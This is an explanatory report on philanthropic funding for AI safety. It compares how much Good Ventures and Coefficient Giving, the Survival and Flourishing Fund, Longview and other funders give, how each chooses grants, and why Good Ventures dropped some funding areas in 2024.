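# Good Ventures compared with other funders of AI safety

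## Who are the main funders of AI safety, and how much does each give?

AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accident, misuse or goals their makers didn't intend. It covers technical research, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and work on the laws and institutions that govern AI. AI companies and governments fund some of this work. The field's independent nonprofits get most of their money from philanthropy, and most of that comes from a few very rich people.

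The biggest donors are Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through a foundation called Good Ventures. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, pays for most of the grants that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommends. Longview Philanthropy mainly advises other wealthy donors. Schmidt Sciences, the foundation of the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy, supports academic science. The FTX Future Fund was also a funder for a few months in 2022, until the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed.

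Coefficient Giving, which recommends most of Good Ventures' grants, was on track in 2026 to commit over $1 billion to AI safety. SFF, a much smaller funder, expected to distribute $20–40 million that year, some of it for climate change and animal welfare.

### Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving

Good Ventures has no staff. In Stanford PACS's interview *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says that she and Moskovitz partnered with GiveWell, a charity evaluator, instead of hiring their own team. The partnership produced a separate research and grantmaking group, which became Open Philanthropy and renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Tuna chairs Coefficient, whose staff typically find and investigate the grants that Good Ventures pays for. The couple have given away more than $5 billion through the foundation, to causes ranging from malaria to farm animals.

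Coefficient Giving works for other donors as well as Good Ventures, though people often use the two names interchangeably, usually with little harm. Tuna puts the other donors' contribution at over $200 million in 2025. Coefficient recommended more than $1 billion in total that year, according to its hiring notice *GCR Grantmakers and Senior Generalists*. So up to a fifth of the money came from donors other than Tuna and Moskovitz. The fraction for AI safety alone could be much higher or lower.

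Coefficient Giving committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training programmes, fellowships and other ways of bringing people into the field), according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $351 million in 2025 and $352 million in August 2026 alone.

Funders may pay out a commitment over several years. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks the progress of AI. That is under $23 million a year. Redwood Research, a lab that works on controlling AI systems that might not be trustworthy, is to get more than $70 million over two years. A single grant can also greatly affect a year's total. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new alignment research organisation called Resolution, equals nearly half of everything it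 committed in 2025.

The $351 million may exclude policy grants, since its description, "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", doesn't mention policy. Coefficient Giving reports that its AI governance and policy team moved over $140 million in 2025. If the $351 million excludes those grants, the 2025 total for AI is closer to $490 million. The AI-related grants in Coefficient's public listings come to about $400 million. A public list can miss grants but should not contain extra ones, so the $351 million probably omits some AI work, unless part of the $400 million went to other catastrophic risks.

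The forecasts for 2026 disagree too. In May Luke Muehlhauser, who leads the policy team, expected around $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures alone, plus more from other donors. Coefficient Giving's hiring notice gives around $1 billion for AI and biosecurity (work such as preventing engineered pandemics) combined. That lower forecast was out of date later in the year, when Coefficient had already committed more than $150 million to biosecurity and still expected to pass $1 billion on AI. Of these figures, only Muehlhauser's separates Good Ventures' AI funding from other donors'.

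### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) describes itself as a virtual fund. It recruits part-time evaluators, and an algorithm combines their judgements into recommended grants, which a donor then funds. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn was the only donor. *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists $34.33 million in recommended grants and $34.92 million in expected payments. The totals differ because some early grants were larger than the final recommendations.

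About $9.7 million of the recommended money was in matching pledges, which Tallinn pays only if the recipient raises money from someone else, so the unconditional part was about $25 million. Roughly $29 million of the full round was for AI, based on sorting the 89 recipients by cause. That figure ranges from $28 million to $31 million depending on how one classifies organisations that do several things. About half of the rest was for biosecurity.

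The Survival and Flourishing Fund's (SFF's) grant rounds totaled about $18 million in 2022, $42 million in 2023 and $24 million in 2024, based on its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*. Its rounds from 2019 through 2025 total about $146 million across all causes, less than half of what Coefficient committed to AI safety in August 2026.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) estimated that it would give $20–40 million in 2026. Of that, $6–12 million is for new themed rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, which leaves $14–28 million for the main round, where most AI applications go. The actual total may well be higher, because every round since the second half of 2022 has exceeded its advance estimate. The 2025 round gave $34 million, compared with a forecast of $10–20 million. SFF planned to announce the main results in September 2026 and the themed ones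 by the end of November, but no announcement was easy to find in early December, so the 2026 figures here are estimates.

### Longview, Schmidt Sciences and two other large funders

Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. It designs giving strategies for major donors, recommends grants to them, and runs a few funds itself. Most of the money it directs therefore belongs to other people, who have the final say. According to its staff, it directed over $60 million in 2025.

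The figure of about $350 million for 2026 is much less certain. Longview's website listed the money it had directed to reducing AI risk since 2018 as $89 million at the end of 2025 and $266 million in June 2026. Doubling the $177 million difference gives the estimate for the full year, but large gifts rarely arrive so evenly. The $89 million also looks a little low, because if more than $60 million of it came in 2025, less than $30 million remains for the previous seven years. That may be right, or the website may have been out of date, in which case part of the apparent increase happened before 2026.

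Schmidt Sciences mainly funds science. Its AI safety programme awarded about $10 million to 27 projects. The programme's 2026 spending is a guess of $20 million, because the foundation did not publish the total for that year's call. Schmidt also runs a broader AI programme, AI2050, which supports academics working to make AI beneficial in the long run. Its 2026 cohort has 28 fellows, according to ELLIS, a European network of machine-learning researchers. Schmidt's figure would be larger if AI2050 were counted as safety funding.

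Two other funders are large enough to affect any estimate of total funding. Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, gave an estimated $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and planned to give up to $100 million in 2026. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, gave nothing to the field in 2025. It planned to give away $1 billion across all causes in 2026 and had announced $130 million in grants by the summer. The usual estimate of $250 million for AI safety is an inference from those two numbers. The foundation's own category, "AI resilience", includes biosecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety.

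### The FTX Future Fund

The Future Fund launched in February 2022 with money from FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, and lasted nine months. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey last updated in January 2025, uses the fund's grant database to estimate that about $20 million had gone to AI safety projects by June 2022 and about $32 million by August. The grants included $5 million to Ought for a research tool called Elicit, and $1.5 million for Lionel Levine's work at Cornell University on the theory of alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their users and designers intend. AI Impacts received $250,000 towards a survey on when AI will exceed human performance. Within about six months, the fund had outspent SFF, which distributed $18 million to all causes in the whole of 2022.

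FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and the fund shut down. Many grantees who had received money after 11 August had to return it as part of the bankruptcy process, so *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* leaves out all grants after the start of August. Even the $32 million may be too high, since the fund may never have paid some of the grants it listed.

### Adding up the totals

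Side by side, the funders look like this.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351M | over $1B | Commitments to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding, from Good Ventures and other donors; may omit policy grants |
| Longview Philanthropy | over $60M | about $350M | Mostly other donors' money, given on Longview's advice; 2026 extrapolated from half a year |
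| OpenAI Foundation | none | about $250M | A guess at the AI safety part of a $1B plan for all causes |
| Macroscopic Ventures | about $30M | up to $100M | An estimate for 2025 and a plan for 2026, which may include other causes |
| SFF | $34M, of which about $29M for AI | $20–40M | Recommendations for all causes in 2025, including conditional pledges; an advance estimate for all causes in 2026 |
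| Schmidt Sciences | about $10M | about $20M | The AI safety programme only; 2026 is a guess |
| Five smaller funds | about $20M | $30–45M | Long-Term Future Fund, Manifund, BlueDot Impact, AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund and the new Lightcone Commons; rough estimates |
| FTX Future Fund | none | none | Closed in November 2022, after about $32M to AI safety that year |

On these numbers, Coefficient accounted for about 70% of the money in 2025, or 72% using the $400 million from its public listings instead. For 2026 its share drops to about 56%, even though its giving nearly triples. The drop depends heavily on Longview and the OpenAI Foundation, whose 2026 figures are the least certain in the table. If both figures were halved, Coefficient's share would be 67%, only slightly below its 2025 share.

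The scale of funding has changed quickly. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of the field, counted more than $1 billion that Moskovitz, Tallinn, Bankman-Fried and the Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin had together given over the years for work on existential risk from AI (Fortune, 2025). Coefficient now expects to commit that much in one year.

The gap between Coefficient and SFF has widened a great deal, though it is hard to say by how much. In 2025, Coefficient's $351 million was about 12 times the roughly $29 million that SFF recommended for AI. For 2023, *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* gives $46 million for Open Philanthropy and $30 million for SFF, a ratio of about 1.5. If these figures are taken at face value, the ratio grew about eightfold in two years.

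Some of that growth surely comes from a change of definition. The survey counts research aimed at risks from advanced AI, while Coefficient's recent totals also include security and fieldbuilding. The $46 million for 2023 and the $168 million for 2024 come from these two ways of counting. If the whole increase between them came from the change of definition, Open Philanthropy's 2023 giving on the newer definition would already have been $168 million. The 2023 ratio would then have been 5.6, and it would have roughly doubled by 2025. The ratio therefore grew between twofold and eightfold, assuming Open Philanthropy did not cut its giving between 2023 and 2024.

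Sums like these also tend to count some money twice. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals and new projects, received $3.1 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 and gave out $6.67 million in total, so adding the two funders' totals counts millions of dollars twice. SFF's 2023 total includes $9.62 million that a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, organised with Tallinn's backing. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* includes a joint request for proposals with Macroscopic that offers around $10 million, and either funder could reasonably list the whole amount. An adviser and the donor it advises can likewise both list the same gift.

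Other errors make the totals too low. Coefficient does not publish every grant, and private gifts from rich individuals may not be recorded anywhere. None of these errors changes the ranking of the largest funders, but they do mean that a difference of ten percentage points in a funder's share is not very meaningful.

### The donors' wealth, and the money still to come

*An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* puts Moskovitz's fortune at over $12 billion and Tallinn's at about $900 million. If we credit all of Coefficient's AI money to Moskovitz, each man's 2025 giving to AI safety came to around 3% of his fortune.

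Both wealth estimates are out of date because both men were early investors in Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a New York Times report that Moskovitz's stake was expected to be worth billions. Tallinn led the company's $124 million funding round in May 2021, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. The current value of Tallinn's stake is unclear, but $900 million is probably much too low an estimate of his total wealth.

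Other shareholders may give far more. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the listing price, though many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027 (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said that Anthropic and OpenAI shareholders together might give around $40 billion a year to all causes if they spent a tenth of their charitable assets annually (Smith 2026, *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*).

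All of this wealth depends on the value of AI companies. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are already heavily exposed to it, and asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years. One commenter thought the chance was "not that low". In such a crash, established and new funders would probably have to cut back at the same time.

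## How do the funders choose grants, and what do they favour?

Coefficient Giving employs full-time grantmakers, who investigate proposals and increasingly recruit people to start the organisations they want to fund. SFF has roughly a dozen outsiders spend about 30 hours each evaluating proposals. Coefficient's method is better for large grants and for building new organisations, while SFF's is better for small or unusual projects that only one evaluator believes in. SFF's process is slow, however, and in 2026 SFF struggled with the number of applications.

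### How Coefficient Giving finds its grants

Most of Coefficient's AI teams specialise in a subject, such as technical research or policy. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (Muehlhauser, 2026) describes three ways money reaches a project. Some people apply, often in response to a request for proposals, which is a public notice of the work Coefficient wants to fund. Existing grantees ask for renewals, and staff try to expand the best of them. Sometimes staff decide that an organisation ought to exist, recruit a founder and help them start it.

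Even with ordinary applications, a funder can do a lot to persuade applicants to be more ambitious. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, Mendel (2025) reports spending most of the job on getting better proposals. Jason Gross, for instance, asked for $10,000 of computing for one experiment. After several conversations, Mendel gave Gross and Rajashree Agrawal $1 million for a more ambitious project, and they founded Theorem, a startup that uses mathematical proof to check software. They said they would probably not have attempted so much without the grant. Mendel was recruiting colleagues, so this is presumably one of the more successful cases.

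Coefficient has few technical specialists. On large grants, Mendel often works with a generalist, who checks things like the health of the organisation's board while Mendel judges the research.

Recruiting founders takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications. Muehlhauser's team still wants to do more recruiting, because nobody has sent in good applications for many of the gaps it sees. The team wants to fund dozens of projects, including a credible scorecard of AI companies and more independent auditors. It closed a request for proposals to free up time for recruiting.

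Coefficient Giving also sped up its decisions in 2026. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator, and investigations are shorter. For example, Coefficient approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. The money is for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

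Grants have become much larger too. Most of Coefficient's grants above $20 million for catastrophic risks date from 2026. The $160 million for Resolution backs a new organisation led by the alignment researcher Geoffrey Irving. Epoch AI's $68 million is a renewal, and is more than double what Coefficient gave Epoch over the previous four years. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity.

One extra signature is a weak check on grants of this size, though the word "typical" may allow for more scrutiny of the largest. Julian Hazell, who left Coefficient's policy team in early 2026, had the impression that AI safety funders in general were investigating grants less rigorously than a year before. That could still be the right choice if grantmakers' time is the main constraint, because investigating one good project carefully delays several others.

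### How the S-Process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) starts with speculation grants, which are fast grants that one person can approve. An application to the main round also serves as a request for one. Between 30 and 40 "Speculators", chosen by Tallinn or an SFF adviser, consider the requests. Most organisations receive the money within a month of approval, according to SFF guidance. A speculation grant also guarantees the applicant a place in the main round. Over 95% of applications evaluated in past rounds had one, so the Speculators largely decide which applicants reach the main round.

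The part-time evaluators, called Recommenders, then skim all the eligible applications and study some of them closely. For each project, a Recommender draws a curve showing how valuable another dollar would be at each level of funding. For example, the first $200,000 might keep a small lab open, while the tenth $200,000 adds little. The Recommenders discuss the applications and adjust their curves during the round.

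The algorithm gives each Recommender a simulated budget and has them take turns spending. On each turn, a Recommender's money goes to the project where the next dollar is worth the most according to that person's curves. Each payment moves the project further along everyone's curves, so a Recommender doesn't pay for something a colleague has already covered.

A made-up case with a single Recommender shows how the curves produce grant amounts. The Recommender has $1 million to divide between two projects, and rates the first dollar at 10 for project A and 6 for project B. For each project, the value of a further dollar falls in a straight line, reaching zero once the project has received $1 million. Project A gets the first $400,000, at which point its next dollar is also worth 6. The algorithm then funds both projects, keeping the values of their next dollars equal, until the money runs out.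 A ends up with $625,000 and B with $375,000, and another dollar to either would be worth 3.75.

Tallinn sets each Recommender's budget by drawing a similar curve that shows how much he values letting that Recommender direct another dollar. He can also adjust the results at the end. SFF then subtracts any speculation grant from the final amount. If the speculation grant was larger, the recipient keeps the difference. The Secure AI Project, for example, had already been awarded $520,000 when the 2025 round recommended $383,000.

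This design favours projects that at least one Recommender is excited about over projects that all of them find acceptable, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2022-H1 S-Process recommendations announcement* explains. In 2025, for example, nearly all of the $1.6 million recommended for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest AI safety organisations, came from one group of three Recommenders, while another group of three gave it nothing.

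Applicants who ask for part of their funding as a matching pledge get a higher rating, because the algorithm counts the outside donations the pledge would bring in.

### Splitting a bill between funders

*Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026), which introduces a new funding platform that builds on SFF's software, describes a related rule for when several donors want to fund the same project. The donors share the cost in proportion to their total budgets, and when one reaches the most it wants to give the project, the others keep contributing.

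Suppose one funder has a budget of $10 million and wants a project to receive up to $100,000. Another has $5 million and wants the project to receive up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, so the larger funder pays about $66,700 and the smaller about $33,300. The smaller funder then pays the remaining $50,000 alone, for a total of about $83,300.

The smaller funder pays more because it wanted the project to receive more. This gives donors a reason to hide their enthusiasm. If the larger funder had pretended to have no interest, the smaller one would have paid the full $150,000. The rule therefore depends on donors being fairly honest with each other, which is easier in a small group whose members expect to meet again next round.

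### What each funder favours

Tallinn's published priorities emphasise restricting AI. His list includes liability laws, certification of data centres and off-switches, alongside more constructive projects. His actual grants cover a much wider range. Habryka mentions grants for longevity research and for a campaign to give rivers legal rights, though most of the money goes to work on very powerful AI.

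SFF's main round has three tracks. In 2026 the Main Track had six Recommenders and expected funding of $10–20 million. The Freedom and Fairness Tracks each had three Recommenders and expected funding of $2–4 million. The Freedom Track covers ways to protect free speech, privacy and self-government as AI spreads. The Fairness Track covers monopolies, discrimination and the interests of people outside the richest countries.

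These budgets were a poor guide in 2025. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund results, the three Freedom Recommenders directed $14.0 million, against an estimate of $2–4 million, and the three Fairness Recommenders directed $1.8 million. This is probably because Tallinn trusted the judgement of one or more of the Freedom Recommenders, rather than because he cares much more about freedom than fairness. Recommenders could support applications from any track, and those aimed only at freedom received just $1.1 million.

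Coefficient funds technical safety, governance and fieldbuilding. One team focuses on what to do if AI transforms the world within a few years, while the others also plan for slower progress. Moskovitz sets some limits on what Good Ventures will pay for.

Longview's priorities depend partly on its clients, but it has more discretion over its own funds, where donors let its staff choose the grants.

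Schmidt Sciences' safety grants go mainly to academics, as part of its much wider support for science. They average about $370,000 each. The foundation and Tallinn have both backed at least one project, the AI Safety Fund, which started in late 2023 with over $10 million from AI companies and philanthropists, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*.

SFF's grants are similar in size to Schmidt's. The median recommendation in 2025 was about $240,000. The largest was $2.0 million for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop. Coefficient also makes small grants, but its $160 million for Resolution is nearly five times SFF's entire 2025 round.

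The two funders have many grantees in common. Both have supported the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism and MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. In 2025 SFF recommended $756,000 for the Centre for the Governance of AI, $783,000 for Tarbell and $289,000 for MATS. Redwood Research and Epoch AI, two of Coefficient's largest recent grantees, got nothing in that round. SFF recommended $1.3 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the LessWrong forum and no longer gets Good Ventures grants through Coefficient. SFF also supports individual theorists, such as John Wentworth ($258,000).

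### Is Coefficient really short of grantmakers?

Muehlhauser wrote in a May 2026 post that a new grantmaker at Coefficient would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and that without enough new grantmakers the money would sit in an account for another year. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and has sometimes been an SFF Recommender, found this hard to believe. He named five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. SFF's part-timers look into groups like these for a month or two and then move millions of dollars. Alexander argued that if this works, Coefficient should be able to do it too, and that if good grantmaking is much harder than this, SFF might be doing harm and should stop.

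Muehlhauser declined to discuss the five, but gave several reasons why a good organisation might still be short of money. It may want other funders to avoid depending on Coefficient. Its extra spending may be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's bar. Coefficient may have funded it recently and be unable to reassess it every few months, or it may be waiting in Coefficient's queue. Muehlhauser also expected new staff on his team to spend much of their time on strategy and on founding organisations, which takes much longer than responding to applications. He believed almost all SFF grants were responses to applications, though SFF also has a committee that can make grants without an application.

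This answers part of Alexander's challenge. SFF can do good by funding things that Coefficient has rejected or not reached, and Coefficient can still need people for slower work. The queue is harder to defend, because a quick partial grant seems better than a long wait when Coefficient already thinks well of an organisation and knows it needs money. Coefficient may have reached a similar view, since it had a project that spring to speed up its process.

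Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, doubted that there was a shortage. He estimated that the field had about 1,400 full-time workers and 50 full-time grantmakers, or 28 workers per grantmaker, and many of those workers are at companies that don't need grants. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that this ratio leaves out the people who would join the field if somebody funded them. That is fair, but it makes the shortage hard to measure, because almost anybody could be in that group.

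SFF's part-time Recommenders are also less efficient than they look. Twelve Recommenders working 30 hours each would have allocated the 2025 money at about $95,000 an hour. Coefficient's technical team expected to make over $140 million in grants that year with three investigators, or roughly $26,000 per investigator-hour over a normal working year. But Recommenders often work far more than 30 hours, and at 90 hours each, SFF's rate drops to about $32,000 an hour. Both figures leave out other people's work, so they show only that the two rates may be close.

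### Strain in SFF's 2026 round

The Recommenders received about 200 applications in 2026, up from about 120 the year before. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI taking part for the fourth time, already knew many of the applicants but still felt badly short of time. He has always spent more than the official 30 hours, sometimes several times more. He thought that nobody could keep track of so many applications at once and that the process was breaking down, although his overall opinion of SFF remained positive.

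Mowshowitz endorsed the specific complaints in *SFF is very suboptimal* (2026), by another Recommender, whom commenters call Zach. One task gave Recommenders an hour to score their interest in 150–200 applications, or about 20 seconds each. Zach read no application in full and says many colleagues relied on AI summaries. The software had bugs and sometimes deleted work. Applicants waited five months after the deadline for a decision.

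Some of the problems could affect who gets money. One experienced Recommender initially set their curves to value further funding at zero once an applicant had $1.7 million, then changed them after Zach objected. A commenter who may have been that Recommender thought the choice made more sense in context, but agreed with the post overall. Zach suspected that few Recommenders understood how their curves worked for matching pledges.

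SFF's organisers disputed several details. They said recommenders only had to form opinions on 50 applications and had tools for dividing up the rest. They also said that they had found four damaged notes, which they could restore, and that Speculators had approved over $8 million in fast grants in April and May. Even so, 50 applications in 30 hours leaves an average of 36 minutes for each, minus any time spent on meetings or skimming.

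Zach still guessed that SFF achieves more than half of what a better system could with the same budget, and thought it was clearly better than nothing. Most of these faults look fixable with shorter applications, better software and fewer proposals per person.

Other weaknesses come from using temporary evaluators. *Considerations against s-process philanthropy*, apparently also by Zach, points out that a permanent foundation can follow a grantee for years and offer money in return for specific promises. A commenter adds that it can look for someone to run a project it thinks should exist. Recommenders who return to their own jobs after a few months can't do much of this, though SFF has some continuity because three to six of them usually come back each year.

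Habryka favours the S-Process because he thinks foundation staff share a reputation and tend to present a united front to their donor, whereas Recommenders have reason to criticise each other's choices. But as Zach notes, Recommenders also have reason to tell the donor what he wants to hear, so competition may not make them more honest. The S-Process does give unusual ideas more than one chance, while at Coefficient a gap in a small team's knowledge can shut out a whole line of research. One critic who had spoken with Coefficient's staff thought most of them lacked the technical understanding to recognise work on the hardest parts of alignment.

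SFF's evaluators often don't know what Coefficient knows. Zach thought they paid too little attention to whether Good Ventures would fund a project anyway. Muehlhauser had private information that made him doubt some of SFF's choices. A commenter suggested that Coefficient tell SFF which applicants were in its queue and which it had judged not worth funding. That would probably prevent some wasted grants, but if Recommenders deferred too much to Coefficient's opinions, applicants would lose much of the benefit of having a second funder.

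## What did Good Ventures stop funding in 2024, and why?

In June 2024 Good Ventures stopped funding a few kinds of AI-related work, mainly projects linked to the rationality community, the network around the LessWrong forum. It also declined to fund research on digital minds, the study of whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally. The AI cuts were probably worth less than $17 million a year, and funding for AI safety as a whole kept growing. Moskovitz said he didn't have the time, energy or conviction to stand behind everything his money supported. Critics thought he was mostly protecting his reputation.

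### The announcement

Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", or strands of work within its larger funding areas. Together they made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, and less than 10% of the grantmaking in any one area. It closed no whole programme and generally planned to keep increasing its grants in the areas it already supported, but by default it would not take on new causes in the near term.

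Good Ventures made the decision, not the staff of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). In *An update from Good Ventures*, Berger (2024) apologised to the affected grantees for the surprise. He warned that the effects would go beyond the work Good Ventures had stopped funding, because Open Philanthropy's staff would now set a higher bar for any grant that might take up Good Ventures' limited attention.

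These changes were not a retreat from AI safety, as Coefficient Giving more than doubled its commitments to the field the following year. In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Berger (2025) thought the roughly $50 million committed to technical research in 2024 was too little, and blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. To catch up, his team invited proposals for at least $40 million of technical work over a few months.

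### What it stopped funding

Neither Good Ventures nor Open Philanthropy published a list of the exits. A few months later, a forum post titled *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024) was still asking grantees what they had lost. Any list of the AI-related exits therefore has to draw on accounts from several people, some better informed than others.

Berger himself named digital minds, which he described as a possible new area that his staff had wanted to explore. By that description, Good Ventures refused to start funding the area rather than stopped funding it. Existing researchers may still have lost money because of the change. A respondent from Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, believed the organisation had lost significant funding for work on digital sentience, but called this speculative.

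Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, is the main source on which groups in the rationality community lost funding. He said Good Ventures stopped funding Lightcone, community-building groups in the Czech Republic, and SPARC and ESPR, two summer programmes for mathematically talented teenagers. Moskovitz didn't confirm each name, but he said he no longer wanted to be responsible for that community, even if funding it seemed to do good on balance.

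SPARC and ESPR may have lost their funding for a reason other than Moskovitz's view of the rationality community. The head of Leaf, which also works with teenagers, reported that Open Philanthropy had stopped making community-building grants aimed at high-school students, a policy that could have ruled out both programmes.

Lightcone's support had also begun to shrink before the announcement. According to Open Philanthropy's *Lightcone Infrastructure General Support 2023* (2023), Lightcone was to get $2.96 million over two years, including a $370,000 "exit grant" for work other than LessWrong and exploratory new projects. Habryka said Open Philanthropy had turned down his other projects after six months of delays. Some of Lightcone's loss therefore came from an earlier decision, which may have been Open Philanthropy's own.

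The limits on conservative-leaning AI policy work are less clear. Habryka claimed that Open Philanthropy wouldn't fund any policy work even slightly right of centre. Muehlhauser thought this was far too strong, but he confirmed that Good Ventures had said it wasn't the right funder for some right-of-centre AI advocacy. His team recommended such projects to other donors, and he said that promising proposals were scarcer than money.

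Other people replied to Habryka with examples of earlier grants, including immigration work at the Niskanen Center and a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. Neither grant was for AI policy, and the second dates from 2021, so they are weak evidence of what Good Ventures would fund in 2024.

Habryka also guessed that Good Ventures would reject most macrostrategy, which is research on the very long-term future of humanity and how to influence it. In October 2025 Good Ventures became open to more work in macrostrategy and right-of-centre AI policy, which suggests that it had been limiting both. Habryka's list also includes human genetic engineering, which isn't AI safety work.

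Outside AI, Good Ventures stopped funding work on the welfare of wild animals and of invertebrates such as farmed shrimp and insects.

### How much money was involved?

Coefficient committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024. If Good Ventures dropped less than 10% of that, the AI work it stopped funding came to less than about $17 million a year. This rough ceiling is calculated here from the two published numbers, and the real figure could be much lower.

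The ceiling assumes that Good Ventures measured its 10% against a total close to $168 million. That total includes other donors' money, which makes the ceiling too high, and may omit some policy grants, which would make it too low. Some of the rationality grants came under a separate programme for building up the field, but this matters less, because if each programme lost under 10%, all of them combined did too.

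The 5% limit is a check on the $17 million ceiling for AI exits. Habryka put Good Ventures' grants on Open Philanthropy's advice at about $600 million a year, so the limit was about $30 million for all causes combined, including the animal work. AI exits of $17 million would have used more than half of that. The remaining Lightcone grant, $2.59 million over two years, was about $1.3 million a year, or 8% of the $17 million ceiling.

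These sums are small for the field as a whole. Coefficient's AI commitments grew by $183 million in 2025, more than ten times the ceiling. But the ceiling leaves out work that Good Ventures never started funding, such as new research on digital minds, and any good proposals that staff stopped sending to Good Ventures. It also doesn't measure how much a particular group depended on the money.

### Moskovitz's reasons

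Good Ventures said it had added too many areas too quickly. Each one took more of its leaders' time than they had planned, and they wanted to focus on a smaller number of strategies they believed in more strongly.

Moskovitz gave a fuller explanation in the comments under Berger's post. He has since deleted his account, so some copies show his comments as anonymous, but a saved profile page and later quotations confirm that he wrote the main ones.

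Moskovitz wrote that every cause took some of his energy, and that this was harder to bear when he lacked conviction. He believed in his political work in 2024, even though it made him anxious about retribution. He had thought about insect welfare for a long time but still wasn't convinced that it was a better use of money than helping chickens, cows or pigs. Each area like this took little energy, but the number of them kept growing. When he chose what to cut, he looked for work that he had little conviction about and that had a high potential for trouble.

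He also felt responsible for what grantees did and didn't want to discover that his money had given a platform to somebody he loathed. One commenter later connected this to Manifest, a conference at Lightcone's venue that was criticized for attendees' racist views. Manifest probably didn't cause the exits, since it took place only a week before Berger's post, and by then Good Ventures had already notified the grantees.

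Moskovitz first tried to deal with the problem one grant at a time. This failed because his impression of a project when he funded it poorly predicted how he would feel about the results. He also did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff. He therefore stopped funding whole categories, knowing that some of the work he dropped would be valuable.

### Was it really about reputation?

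Habryka called "limited capacity" a euphemism. He suspected that Moskovitz and Tuna didn't value some of the work, and that they wanted to avoid projects that were bad for their reputation or seemed "weird" in ways that might hurt them. Moskovitz replied that he thought all of it was valuable in expectation, but that Habryka was basically right about the second point. He added that the drawbacks affected the wider movement too. Research on digital minds, for example, might lead people to think AI is only dangerous if it becomes conscious, as in the *Terminator* films.

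He withdrew part of this reply when readers took it to mean the whole decision was about public relations. He said "PR risk" was too narrow a description because attention, capacity for stress and political influence were also limited.

Habryka repeated his view in *Bandwidth Rules Everything Around Me*, a podcast interview co-hosted by Timothy Telleen-Lawton. He said Moskovitz had become more worried about his reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024. After that, according to Habryka, a good project had to be *obviously* safe for his reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. A commenter objected that this left out Moskovitz's other reasons. Habryka answered that Moskovitz had confirmed the broad picture and was uncomfortable with what it implied.

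Another commenter noticed that most of the past year's bad press about effective altruism, the movement to do as much good as possible with limited resources, concerned work that Good Ventures still funded. Journalists had mostly criticised AI risk research and the billionaires behind it, and paid little attention to digital minds. Moskovitz accepted that plenty of criticism would remain but thought cutting some areas would reduce it.

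This is good evidence that he didn't care only about reputation, because if he had, AI safety would have been an obvious thing to cut. It fits his own account better, since a donor who believes strongly in AI safety may accept a lot of criticism for it but drop work he finds less convincing as soon as it causes trouble. Reputation was clearly one of his concerns, but outsiders can't tell how much it counted compared with the others.

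### A blacklist?

Habryka objected more specifically to how Good Ventures carried out the decision. He argued that a funder that leaves a cause should still be able to support an organisation's work in other causes. He said some organisations had instead become ineligible for any grant because of their ideas or associations, however useful their AI safety work was, and that several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed this to him.

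Moskovitz defended the use of "broad strokes" as a practical necessity because he couldn't get to know every grantee, and so came close to conceding Habryka's point. Habryka isn't neutral, since his organisation lost funding and he considers Open Philanthropy's grants harmful overall. But the two men disagree mostly about whether the policy was justified, rather than about what it was.

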